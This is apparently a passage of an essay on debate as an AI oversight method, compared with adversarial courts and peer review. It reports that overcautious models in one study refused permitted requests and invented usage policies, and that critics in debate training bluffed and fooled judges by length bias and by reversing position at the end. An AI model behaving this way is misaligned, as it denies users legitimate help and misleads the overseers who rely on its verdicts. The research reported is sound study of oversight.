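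All of these results depended on limiting the critic's visible text to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

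In the model of fallible judges from the first section, the 150-word limit lowers f, the chance that the judge accepts a spurious critique. It may also lower j, the chance that the judge accepts a valid critique, if a subtle error takes more than 150 words to explain.

The DeepMind team also tried simpler remedies. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the proposer hacked the judge faster than before. Making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and eventually led to worse hacking. Training on only a fifth of the problems sped up both learning and hacking. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across questions, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics, so a trick for fooling the judge on a few problems easily carries over to the rest.

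Irving and colleagues warned in 2018 that debaters might cycle between honesty and lying. When the DeepMind researchers matched proposers and critics from different stages of training, they found that both improved early and then reached a fairly stable balance, with no clear cycles.

### Right answers can pay even when the judge rejects them

Another experiment from 2026 seems at first to contradict DeepMind's. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. In the shorter format, a proposer gave a solution and a critic replied. In the longer one, the proposer could then answer the critique, and the critic spoke again.

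The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh language, whether or not it was wrong. In the longer format, it also learned to agree at first that the solution appeared correct, then denounce it in the last speech, when the proposer could no longer answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions. Yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising and ended higher than when it trained with the judge alone. With a second judge as capable as the debaters, the critic learned similar behaviour more slowly, and debate had no clear advantage.

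These results come from a single run of each format. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that the problems were too easy for the Qwen model and that the researchers therefore handicapped it by capping the length of its reasoning.

The formula r(j − f), the advantage of a true claim over a false one, shows how verdicts can get worse while answers get better. Suppose the critic finds a real flaw in 80 per cent of wrong solutions (r = 0.8), and its new rhetoric makes the judge more likely to accept any objection, valid or not. The numbers below are invented.

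| | Before the critic learns to exaggerate (j = 0.7, f = 0.1) | Afterwards (j = 0.95, f = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that the judge approves | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong answers that the judge approves | 42% | 10% |
| Advantage of a right answer | 48 points | 20 points |
| Correct verdicts if 60% of answers are right | 77% | 54% |

The judge now rejects most right answers and is hardly more accurate than a coin flip, but it is still three times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. Training depends on this difference because the algorithm compares each attempt with the average of eight attempts at the same problem. If half of them are right, the right ones score 24 points above the average before the critic changes and 10 points above it afterwards. The proposer therefore still learns to give right answers, but more slowly.

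The research group Arcadia Alignment likewise notes about its own experiments that verdicts only have to be informative on average. Learning stops if f rises to equal j. That may have happened in DeepMind's runs without a word limit, since both must have risen close to 1 for the critic to win almost every time.

Whether spurious critiques are a problem depends on what the training is for. Brown-Cohen and Kenton would discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as forcefully as possible whatever the facts, and they accept that it may lie. A developer who also wanted to rely on the verdicts would have to worry about a lying critic. In both experiments, the model that learned to bluff as a critic also wrote the solutions, and neither team tested whether the bluffing carried over to other work.

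### Who speaks last

The critic in these experiments had an advantage whether or not it was right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that the proposer has to write a solution that withstands any objection, while the critic sees the finished solution and needs only one objection that convinces the judge. If nobody can reply to the critic, it loses nothing by making up a flaw.

Kenton and colleagues tested a rebuttal that gave the proposer the last word. With the standard judge, this brought no benefit, because the judge already resisted hacking well. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written reply to fewer than 50 words. Against this judge, the critic bluffed constantly. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely accused the proposer of misreading the question, and put its claims in bold and capitals.

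With the rebuttal, the weakened judge went back to examining mathematical details, and the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and no rebuttal. The proposer's rebuttals were not well argued either, since they contained just as many capitals and accused the critic. The judge still seems to have benefited from hearing both sides of the disputed step.

The last word can also help the wrong side. When Arcadia Alignment added a rebuttal to debates about programs and visual puzzles, the proposer became more accurate. When it added one to debates about proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, the proposer won more often but was right less often. A rebuttal probably helps when the judge can follow it well enough to see who is right, but a judge that cannot tell whether a line of Lean code is valid just gets another confident claim it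 cannot check.

The researchers who saw the critic reverse its position suggested either having both sides make their final statements simultaneously or penalising the critic heavily when the proposer shows that an objection is spurious. The second change would discourage bluffing, but it requires a judge who can recognise a bluff.

### Whether the critic has to learn

If training tends to turn critics into bluffers, it might be better to leave them untrained. Arcadia Alignment compared trained and untrained critics using a method that needs less compute than reinforcement learning. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker model scored the results. The researchers then calculated what would happen if each debater wrote several versions and used the one that did best with the judge, a procedure called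 best-of-n.

With N candidates ranked from worst (1) to best (N), best-of-n picks the candidate with rank k with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that none of the n draws ranks above k, and the second is the chance that all of them rank below it. With 50 candidates and n = 10, the selected candidate is among the top five 65 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if it were chosen at random. Increasing n simulates longer training.

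On programming questions, selecting solutions the judge favored raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. But selecting the most effective critiques or the best rebuttals made almost no further difference to accuracy on any of the three kinds of task. In a follow-up analysis, most of the benefit of the extra samples came from judging each solution against many ordinary critiques and averaging the results.

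In one case where better critiques helped, a program used a made-up formula for the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. A weak critique checked several small cases and wrongly concluded that the formula fitted them all, and the judge gave the program a 59 per cent chance of being right. A stronger critique showed that the formula gives 6 steps for a centre with two end points and said the true value is 4. With that critique, the judge's estimate fell to zero.

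The true value is 5, because the walker takes one step to the first end point, one step back, and an average of three more to reach the other end point. The critic was right that the program was wrong, but the judge accepted the critic's evidence without catching the mistake in it.

DeepMind's results suggest the opposite. In preliminary runs with frozen critics, debate did no better than the judge alone, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. The two findings may be compatible. Best-of-n can only choose among outputs a model already produces, and a fixed critic may be able to handle those. Reinforcement learning can gradually produce tricks the model would never have tried at first, such as impersonating the judge, which a fixed critic may not handle. The Arcadia study also covered only 28 questions, and its researchers say it could have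 missed small benefits from a stronger critic.

### When the incentives are right but nobody learns

In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) implemented prover-estimator debate with small Llama models and reading-comprehension questions. As in the theory, the estimator assigned a probability to each part of the prover's claim. A stronger AI model decided whether the final claims were true.

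Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent, and in a sample debate its probabilities were all close to 50 per cent. The prover hardly changed from its starting model, and its reward stayed negative or near zero. Its smaller claims often had little to do with the original claim.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what a model can learn from noisy rewards. If the prover splits a claim into irrelevant parts, knowing whether those parts are true does not help the estimator judge the claim. The estimator therefore gets no useful practice, and the prover earns no more for a good division than for a bad one. Training may then never get near the equilibrium in which honesty wins, which would make that equilibrium of little use in practice.

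The evidence doesn't support the paper's stronger conclusion that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale. The main experiments used a model with 1 billion parameters, and the largest model, with 8 billion, trained for only 120 iterations. The debates were also too shallow to test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol is meant to solve. The paper proposes training the estimator on well-formed claims before letting the two sides compete.

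### Questions without an answer key

People who train models by debate mostly want to use it on tasks with no answer key, such as assessing research plans, long reports or the maintainability of code. Mathematics is a favourable place to start because each problem has one right answer, a single wrong step can settle the dispute, and the judge can sometimes work out the answer itself. DeepMind's judge could do so for two thirds of the problems. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it substantially harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive or flattering argument when no objective answer exists.

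Teaching a critic to convince a judge of the truth proved difficult even in mathematics. In one experiment, researchers rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict on a solution. The critic could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it was slow to learn how to persuade the judge. Researchers could not give that reward on questions of taste or strategy, because they would have no answer key.

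Judge hacking on open-ended tasks can also be hard to detect. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to satisfy a judge that reasons before giving a score. The model learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and add an assessment praising its own refusal. A much larger model, which the researchers treated as the standard of quality, gave these answers high scores. On a public creative writing test with another judge, the trained model beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time.

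That result complicates Brown-Cohen and Kenton's proposed next step, which is to try debate on open-ended tasks with a more powerful AI model in place of the answer key. If the trained model has found a trick that also fools the more powerful one, the trick will look like an improvement. Liu and colleagues trained their model without a critic. A critic might well have objected that the policy did not exist, but the judge would then have had to decide which of the two was making things up.

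## Opposing parties in court

Courts have long experience of deciding which of two opponents is lying. In adversarial procedure, traditional in common-law countries such as England and the United States, the parties find the evidence and choose what to present, and a judge or jury decides on that basis. In inquisitorial procedure, traditional in continental Europe, the judge leads the inquiry, chooses the witnesses and questions them. Emons and Fluet (2011) point out in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* that the parties in civil cases supply most of the evidence under both systems. The main difference in these cases is how far the judge controls what the parties present.

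Adversarial courts also restrict how the parties may compete. Disclosure rules can require them to hand over relevant documents before trial. Each side can cross-examine the other's witnesses. Witnesses who knowingly lie risk prosecution for perjury, and judges can exclude expert evidence they consider unreliable. Most of the AI debates described above allowed rebuttal but had no separate penalty for lying.

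### What a judge can learn from silence

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) argues that adversarial procedure is superior to inquisitorial procedure even when the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. The advantage comes from the burden of proof, which determines who loses when neither party proves anything.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a dispute is equally likely to favour either side. The plaintiff finds decisive proof of the truth 80 per cent of the time and the defendant 40 per cent, and each can hide the proof but not fake it. An inquisitorial judge finds it 60 per cent of the time, the average of the two, and otherwise guesses, so the judge is right in 80 per cent of cases.

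An adversarial judge can put the burden of proof on the plaintiff, who is better informed. If neither side produces proof, the defendant wins. A defendant who is in the right always wins, and a plaintiff who is in the right wins 80 per cent of the time. The judge is right in 90 per cent of cases without investigating, because a plaintiff who is in the right can usually prove it, so one who offers no proof is probably in the wrong.

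If the judge puts the burden on the defendant instead, accuracy falls to 70 per cent, lower than under the inquisitorial procedure. If both parties find proof 60 per cent of the time, both procedures are 80 per cent accurate. In this example, the adversarial procedure's advantage depends entirely on the judge knowing which side is more likely to have the evidence. Milgrom's furnace buyer needed similar knowledge to interpret a seller's silence.

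An opponent also needs some idea of what the other side is hiding. Block and colleagues (2000) found in a laboratory experiment that adversarial procedure revealed more than inquisitorial procedure when the parties' information was correlated, and less when the information was private to one party. Correlated information meant that what one party knew gave a clue to what the other knew. The debates about hidden stories were closer to the correlated case, since both debaters could read the whole text.

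### Averaging the extremes

Parties who know more about their dispute than any judge also have reasons to present evidence selectively. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, treat this as a statistical problem. In their model, an adversarial court bases its decision on the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while an ideal inquisitorial court averages a neutral sample. They find that neither system is always better.

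Suppose a court has to determine the cost of repairing a building. The true cost is $50,000, and five builders have given estimates. The plaintiff presents the highest estimate, the defendant presents the lowest, and the adversarial court picks the midpoint.

| Five estimates (thousands of dollars) | Average of all five | Midpoint of the highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 41, 42, 44, 45, 59 | 46.2 | 50 |
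| 44, 48, 50, 52, 86 | 56 | 65 |

The adversarial court does better with the first set of estimates and worse with the second, where a single wild estimate raises its answer by $15,000. Which method is better in the long run depends on the kind of errors builders make. If every estimate between $40,000 and $60,000 is equally likely and there are 20 of them, the typical error (standard deviation) is about $660 for the midpoint and $1,290 for the average. If builders are usually close but occasionally far off, the average is safer.

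The midpoint also favours whichever side can collect more estimates. If estimates are spread evenly between $40,000 and $60,000, a plaintiff who collects 19 can expect the highest to be $59,000, while a defendant who can afford only three can expect the lowest to be $45,000. The midpoint is then $52,000, although nobody has lied and both sides drew on the same pool of builders.

The parties can also choose how to interpret the evidence. *Adversarial Decision Making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a court that must pick one of two interpretations and cannot perfectly tell which is more plausible. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but benefits its party more if it does. In equilibrium, the court's decisions are biased towards the party with the less likely, more extreme interpretation. The bias disappears as the court gets better at judging plausibility or as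 the amount of evidence grows.

### The cost of exaggeration

Producing or distorting evidence costs money. Emons and Fluet model a dispute over damages in which both parties learn the true amount, while the judge knows only how such amounts usually vary. They first assume that a party can either pay a fixed cost to prove the true amount or stay silent.

Suppose damages average $100,000 and proof costs $10,000. The plaintiff then provides proof only if the true amount is at least $110,000, and the defendant only if it is at most $90,000. In between, both stay silent and the judge awards $100,000. The parties therefore pay for proof only when the judge's error would otherwise be large. An inquisitorial judge in this model cannot do this, because the judge decides whether to hear evidence before knowing anything about the particular case.

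Which procedure leads to a smaller loss for society depends on how much society values accuracy. Emons and Fluet calculate this loss by multiplying the square of the judge's error by a weight, θ, and adding the cost of testimony. With a standard deviation of $20,000 and all amounts in thousands of dollars, the expected losses are as follows:

| Weight on accuracy (θ) | Adversarial | Inquisitorial | What the inquisitorial judge does |
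|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.3 | 4 | Hears nobody |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 10 | Hears one party |
| 1 | 18.5 | 10 | Hears one party |

Adversarial procedure does better only when accuracy matters a moderate amount. If accuracy matters little, the parties spend too much on proof, and if it matters a great deal, they stay silent too often.

Emons and Fluet then let the parties exaggerate, at a cost that rises with the size of the exaggeration. For example, an expert witness might charge more for a more misleading report. A slight exaggeration costs almost nothing, so whoever testifies always exaggerates. The judge expects this and subtracts the right amount, so the judge usually still reaches the true figure and the money spent on exaggerating is wasted.

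An inquisitorial judge can reduce this waste by hearing both sides. The judge then gives each testimony less weight, so each party gains less by exaggerating, and the two together spend less on distortion than a single witness would. When distorting testimony is expensive but giving it is otherwise cheap, inquisitorial procedure does better regardless of how much society values accuracy.

All of this depends on the judge knowing how much each side exaggerates. A judge who underestimated the exaggeration would award too much when the plaintiff testified and too little when the defendant did.

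### Experts who profit from wrong answers

Researchers can rarely tell whether a real verdict was correct. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth*, avoided the problem by replacing trials with mathematics questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. They gave 324 students 60 seconds to choose between two answers. A student earned 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one.

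For each question in the main experiment, two students drawn at random saw the correct answer and acted as experts. Each told the others, usually 11 people, which answer to choose. One expert gained 50 cents for every right answer the listeners gave and lost 50 cents for every wrong one, and the other had the opposite incentives. The listeners knew this but not which expert was which. According to the theory of cheap talk, they should have ignored both.

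With no further rules, students who heard the experts were an estimated 14 percentage points more likely to answer correctly than students who had no experts, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The benefit came from questions on which both experts gave the true answer, where the chance of a correct answer rose by 37 points. The students apparently assumed that two opponents who agreed must be right, which worked well because both experts lied on only two occasions.

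The researchers then added penalties and checks. In some rounds, an expert who lied lost $15, $5 or $1. In others, the researchers silently replaced false statements with true ones, either always or half the time. In a third set, the experts exchanged up to three reasons each, and the listeners read the transcript.

*Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) used the same experiments to compare students who scored 680 or more on the SAT mathematics section with students who scored 660 or less. It also separated questions that most students could answer unaided from those that most could not.

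| What the students heard | Change in chance of a right answer | Earnings: lower scorers | Earnings: higher scorers | Earnings: easy questions | Earnings: hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | – | 9¢ | 16¢ | 29¢ | 2¢ |
| Opposing experts | +14 points | 7¢ | 19¢ | 25¢ | 13¢ |
| Experts giving reasons | +44 | 27¢ | 34¢ | 45¢ | 12¢ |
| Lies corrected half the time | +23 | 32¢ | 29¢ | 50¢ | −9¢ |
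| Lies always corrected | +54 | 26¢ | 32¢ | 45¢ | 38¢ |
| $1 penalty for lying | +51 | 28¢ | 32¢ | 44¢ | 36¢ |
| $15 penalty for lying | +56 | 35¢ | 36¢ | 53¢ | 40¢ |

The earnings are statistical estimates per question, which is why one of them exceeds the 50 cents that a student could actually earn.

Opposing experts alone did not help the weaker students catch up. The weaker students earned 7 cents per question while the stronger students earned 19, probably because the stronger ones could work out for themselves which expert was lying. Once the experts gave reasons or faced penalties, both groups earned more, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

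Reasons helped even though they did not make either expert more honest. The expert who profited from wrong answers lied every time, and the other always told the truth. But reasons helped only on easy questions. On hard ones, students earned 12 cents with reasons and 13 cents without them. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the reasons were too difficult to follow, or that the exchange turned into mutual accusations of lying. The lack of benefit on hard questions is a serious problem for debate, which is meant to help judges with questions they cannot answer alone.

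#### Why a dollar was enough

With 11 listeners, a $15 penalty for lying means that an expert always does worse by lying than by telling the truth. A liar gains at most $5.50 before paying the penalty, which leaves a loss of at least $9.50, while an expert who tells the truth loses at most $5.50.

A $1 penalty for lying raised the experts' chance of telling the truth by 41 percentage points, compared with 44 for a $15 penalty, even though $1 is much less than an expert could gain by lying. When a lie moves a listener from the right answer to the wrong one, the liar gains 50 cents instead of losing 50, a difference of $1. With the $1 penalty, a lie therefore pays only if it changes more than one answer. Experts may have doubted that they could change that many when the listeners knew that one of the two experts wanted to mislead them.

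Checking without a penalty had little effect on honesty, because an expert who was caught lost nothing by lying. Correcting lies half the time raised truth-telling by 5 points, which could easily be chance. Adding a $1 fine for those who were caught increased the effect to 41 points, the same as a certain $1 penalty. Lying is profitable in the same cases under both, since a 50 per cent chance of correction halves both the expected gain from lying and the expected fine.

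These results support penalizing critics for spurious objections, as was suggested after one of the AI training experiments. However, the experimenters knew the correct answers, so they never fined an honest expert. A court has to establish that a witness knowingly lied, which is especially difficult when an expert gives an opinion.

### When jurors distrust every expert

In the United States, judges decide whether a jury may hear an expert. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told them to consider whether the expert's theory is falsifiable, how often the method gives wrong results, and whether the research has passed peer review and gained general acceptance among scientists. The Court expected cross-examination and opposing evidence to limit the harm from any unreliable science that judges still admitted.

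*The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors* (Levett and Kovera, 2008) tested the last of these safeguards. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which a defence expert relied on research of varying quality. Some also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who either criticised the first expert's methods or did not address them.

Jurors who read the opposing testimony became sceptical of all the experts and returned more guilty verdicts. This happened whether or not the defence expert's research was valid, and whether or not the prosecution's expert discussed its methods. In the model of fallible judges, these jurors had nearly equal values of j and f, because valid and empty criticisms were equally damaging. In that case, rebuttal changes verdicts without giving the honest side an advantage.

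Kovera reviews three decades of related experiments in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. The experiments suggest that the problem starts well before the jury hears anything. When judges read about a psychologist's planned testimony in a sexual harassment case, the quality of the underlying study did not affect whether they would admit the testimony. Attorneys who read the same materials were no better at telling good studies from bad ones. Ninety-five per cent of them said they would try to have the testimony excluded, and they questioned the design of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones.

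Those attorneys had every incentive to find real flaws but lacked the training to recognise them. They objected to good and bad research equally often, so even a perfect jury would have learned little from their objections.

Some forms of rebuttal did help. A scientifically informed cross-examination helped mock jurors notice that a study lacked a control group, but not that a test was unreliable or that a study failed to measure what it was supposed to. An opposing expert helped when a visual demonstration took the jurors through the flaws one by one and explained why each undermined the conclusion. This probably made the criticism easier to check, much as theoretical debate protocols make checking easier by narrowing a dispute to one small step.

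### Questions that expose lies and questions that create them

The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth", but he also warned that a lawyer could use it to make the truth appear false. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) investigates when each is likely to happen. It compares a trial without questioning, one with cross-examination, and one in which the witness's own side can ask further questions after cross-examination (redirect examination).

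In their model, the parties cannot lie outright but can withhold evidence. A plaintiff presents a favourable document, and the judge wonders whether there is a second, damaging one. The defendant's lawyer asks questions that people who are hiding something tend to answer badly. But the lawyer wants to win rather than find the truth, so the lawyer chooses questions that trip up as many witnesses as possible while the judge is still just willing to hold a bad answer against them.

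In an invented example, 100 plaintiffs present such a document. Of these, 70 are honest and in the right, and 30 are concealing proof that they are wrong. Without questioning, the judge believes them all and makes 30 mistakes. Suppose that under aggressive questioning, all 30 who are concealing something do badly, but so do 30 of the honest ones. A plaintiff who does badly is then as likely to be honest as not, and Fluet and Lanzi assume that the judge finds for the defendant in that case. The judge still makes 30 mistakes, but now by ruling against honest plaintiffs.

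Redirect examination lets a plaintiff's lawyer ask the questions the cross-examiner avoided. Suppose it restores the credibility of 25 of the 30 honest plaintiffs who did badly under cross-examination and 10 of the 30 dishonest ones. Five honest plaintiffs now lose and 10 dishonest ones win, so the number of mistakes falls from 30 to 15.

Questioning also leads both parties to search less for evidence. Plaintiffs are less likely to win with what they find, and defendants can discredit a witness instead of finding evidence. Fluet and Lanzi calculate both effects in a numerical example.

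| | No questioning | Cross-examination only | Cross-examination and redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the plaintiff finds the evidence | 85.6% | 79.4% | 84.4% |
| Chance that the defendant finds it | 50.3% | 30.8% | 41.2% |
| Plaintiffs with nothing to hide who fail questioning | – | 44.0% | 4.8% |
| Concealing plaintiffs who fail questioning | – | 84.9% | 54.5% |
| Correct verdicts | 76.8% | 73.7% | 77.4% |

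Compared with no questioning at all, cross-examination alone makes verdicts less accurate, while cross-examination followed by redirect makes them slightly more accurate. The judge in the model understands everyone's incentives and draws the best possible conclusion from every answer, but still reaches less accurate verdicts when only one side chooses the questions.

Redirect does not always fully reverse the loss of accuracy caused by cross-examination. When Fluet and Lanzi changed the example so that the available questions more easily made a plaintiff look deceitful, accuracy was 76.8 per cent without questioning, 71.7 per cent with cross-examination alone and 76.0 per cent with redirect added. A judge with direct access to all the evidence would have been right 85 per cent of the time in either version of the example.

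When the side that called a witness can question them again after cross-examination, which is called redirect, the questioning reveals as much as it would if a neutral judge had chosen the questions. Some courts and tribunals therefore leave part of the questioning to the judge. During a dispute over how American colleges should hear sexual assault cases, one proposal was for the accused to submit questions to a neutral examiner, who would select the most useful ones.

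The theory fits the DeepMind experiment in which a weakened judge did better once the proposer could answer the critic. It also suggests that mandatory disclosure can leave the court with less evidence. Fluet and Lanzi note that parties often search partly because they have the right to keep unfavourable findings secret.

### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers' use of AI has created an unplanned test of how well opponents and judges catch false claims. Language models sometimes invent court decisions that support a lawyer's argument, with names and quotations. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin, collects court decisions that deal with such material.

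The database contained about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90 per cent of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 the total had reached 2,184, an increase of about five cases a day, and 1,492 of the cases came from the United States, as the legal technology vendor Vaquill (2026) reports. The database includes only cases in which somebody noticed the problem and a court wrote about it, so it cannot show what share of false citations go undetected.

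Both opponents and judges have caught false citations generated by AI. In a Utah case, *Garner v. Kadince*, the opposing side showed that a cited decision, *Royer v. Nelson*, existed only in ChatGPT's output, as Charlotin records. An unlicensed law clerk had produced the citation, and nobody had checked the document before filing it. In a Delaware federal case, the court itself found the false citations and fined two lawyers, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Individual cases like these do not show whether opponents or judges catch false citations more often.

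Courts are unusually well suited to catching invented cases. An opponent can search a legal database for a cited case in minutes, and the judge can repeat the search. Because only one side can win, the opponent also gains from the damage a false citation does to the other side's credibility. Courts can also make the offender pay for the work. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a case with sanctions against a lawyer who had filed false citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. In the earlier model, such an order refunds the cost of a search, c, which makes searching worthwhile even when the chance of finding something is small.

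Catching these errors has not stopped lawyers from making them. Penalties deter people who know they are lying, but many of these lawyers seem not to have known that the citations were false. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a change to one American state's court rules that requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately. This gives the job of checking to the filer, who can do it first. Filers who use specialised research software still need to check, because a 2025 study that the library cites found that such tools produced false information 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

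A false citation also does not necessarily decide the case. Charlotin told the news agency AFP that some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). A truth-tracking contest should work this way, although the opponent and the court have still lost time and money on a nonexistent precedent.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, notes that the database also covers subtler errors, including false quotations from real cases, misrepresentations of what they decided, and citations of decisions that courts have since overturned. A quick search confirms that a misrepresented case exists, so an opponent has to read the decision to discover the problem. Opponents are also less dependable as a check if both sides delegate the checking to AI. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases* (Amir, June 2026) reports that a judge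 removed the lawyers from a dispute after finding that both sides were using AI to argue it.

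## Peer review of scientific papers

The Supreme Court told judges to consider whether an expert's work had passed peer review, which let courts rely on the result of an earlier contest. An author submits a paper to a journal, and an editor asks a few experts in the field, called referees or reviewers, to look for faults and recommend whether to publish. The editor acts as the judge, and each referee is partly a critic and partly an adviser to the editor.

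In machine learning, the main conferences serve the role of journals, and researchers called area chairs do most of the editors' work. Authors usually see the referees' reports before the decision and can answer them in a rebuttal. Under the 2026 rules of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the author can reply, then the referee, then the author again, each time in up to 5,000 characters.

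A referee who exposes a false claim usually gains nothing, whereas a defendant who exposes one in court keeps the money in dispute. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* points out that most referees work without training or reward. They also check papers in their own time. In the model of fallible judges, G, the gain from exposing a false claim, is therefore almost zero, so no self-interested referee would search for errors. Referees who do search have motives outside the model, such as altruism or a wish to keep up with the field. But a referee also gains little by inventing a flaw, unless the author is a rival. The AI critics in debate training, by contrast, earned rewards for every vote the proposer lost.

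The organisers of ICLR, another large machine learning conference, distinguish between a paper's correctness and its significance. They consider correctness mostly objective, though it can take a huge amount of work to verify, and significance entirely subjective. A referee would have to rerun a statistical analysis to check it properly. According to *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, referees seldom have the data or code, and wouldn't realistically have time to use them.

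ICML has tried to change referees' incentives. With some exceptions, each submission must include a nomination of one qualified referee, and under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, people who neglect their reviewing may have all their own papers rejected. This discourages late and obviously careless reports. It does less to encourage referees to search for hidden errors, because an area chair cannot tell that a referee missed an error without finding it first.

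### How many errors referees find

Researchers have planted errors in papers to measure what referees overlook. In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, and sent it to 420 referees. The 221 who replied commented on two of the eight on average, and *The Peer Review Process* notes that none found more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names from the referees nor asking referees to sign their reports made a significant difference to the number they found.

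*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 referees from the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The researchers sent each referee three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors. The referees found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the referees after the first paper had only a slight effect.

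These referees found about 30 per cent of the major errors. If three referees each had an independent 30 per cent chance of spotting any given error, at least one would spot it 66 per cent of the time. In practice, some errors are easier to find than others, which makes extra referees less useful. Suppose each referee has a 60 per cent chance of spotting the easiest third of errors and a 15 per cent chance of spotting the rest. Each still finds 30 per cent on average, but the three together find only 57 per cent.

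The trial suggests that errors differ in this way. In all three papers, the error referees found most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how the researchers had assigned patients to treatments. Over 60 per cent of the referees who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of the other referees.

Adding an expert may help more than training the existing referees. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reviewed 22 randomised trials and found little evidence that training or checklists work. In two of the trials, both at the same journal, adding a referee with statistical expertise improved the final papers.

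### Two committees judging the same papers

Even if referees found every error, they would still have to agree on which papers deserved publication. In 2014 and again in 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS gave about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second.

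| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

The committees did better than chance, but each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 2021 disagreement rate is slightly too low because it counts 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews as agreements. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 27 per cent, compared with about 39 per cent if they had decided at random. They agreed least about the best work, with one committee choosing 29 papers for special presentations and the other 25, but only three papers appearing on both lists.

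Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to the referees' scores. They divided each score into a part shared by all of the paper's referees (variance 1.28), the referee's general leniency (0.24), and the referee's personal opinion of the paper (1.27). Once they removed leniency, half of the remaining variation was personal opinion. This predicts a correlation of about 0.50 between the two committees' scores, close to the observed 0.55.

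Most of the disagreement in 2021 seems to have been about the papers' merits, not errors that one committee had missed. NeurIPS accepted any paper that either committee wanted, unless someone had found a fatal flaw. It rejected four of the 203 disputed papers because of such a flaw, and in two other cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. These numbers don't include errors that both committees missed.

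Agreement would not prove that the committees were right either. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. Using later citations as a rough measure of impact, Cortes and Lawrence found that referees' scores correlated significantly with citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. They concluded that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure attention, though, and false results can also be cited often.

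### What a rebuttal changes

Authors can reply to their referees, but they rarely change a referee's score. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compared about 73,000 scores before and after the rebuttal stage.

| Change in a referee's score | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 75% |
| Raised | 17% | 23% |
| Lowered | 1% | 1% |

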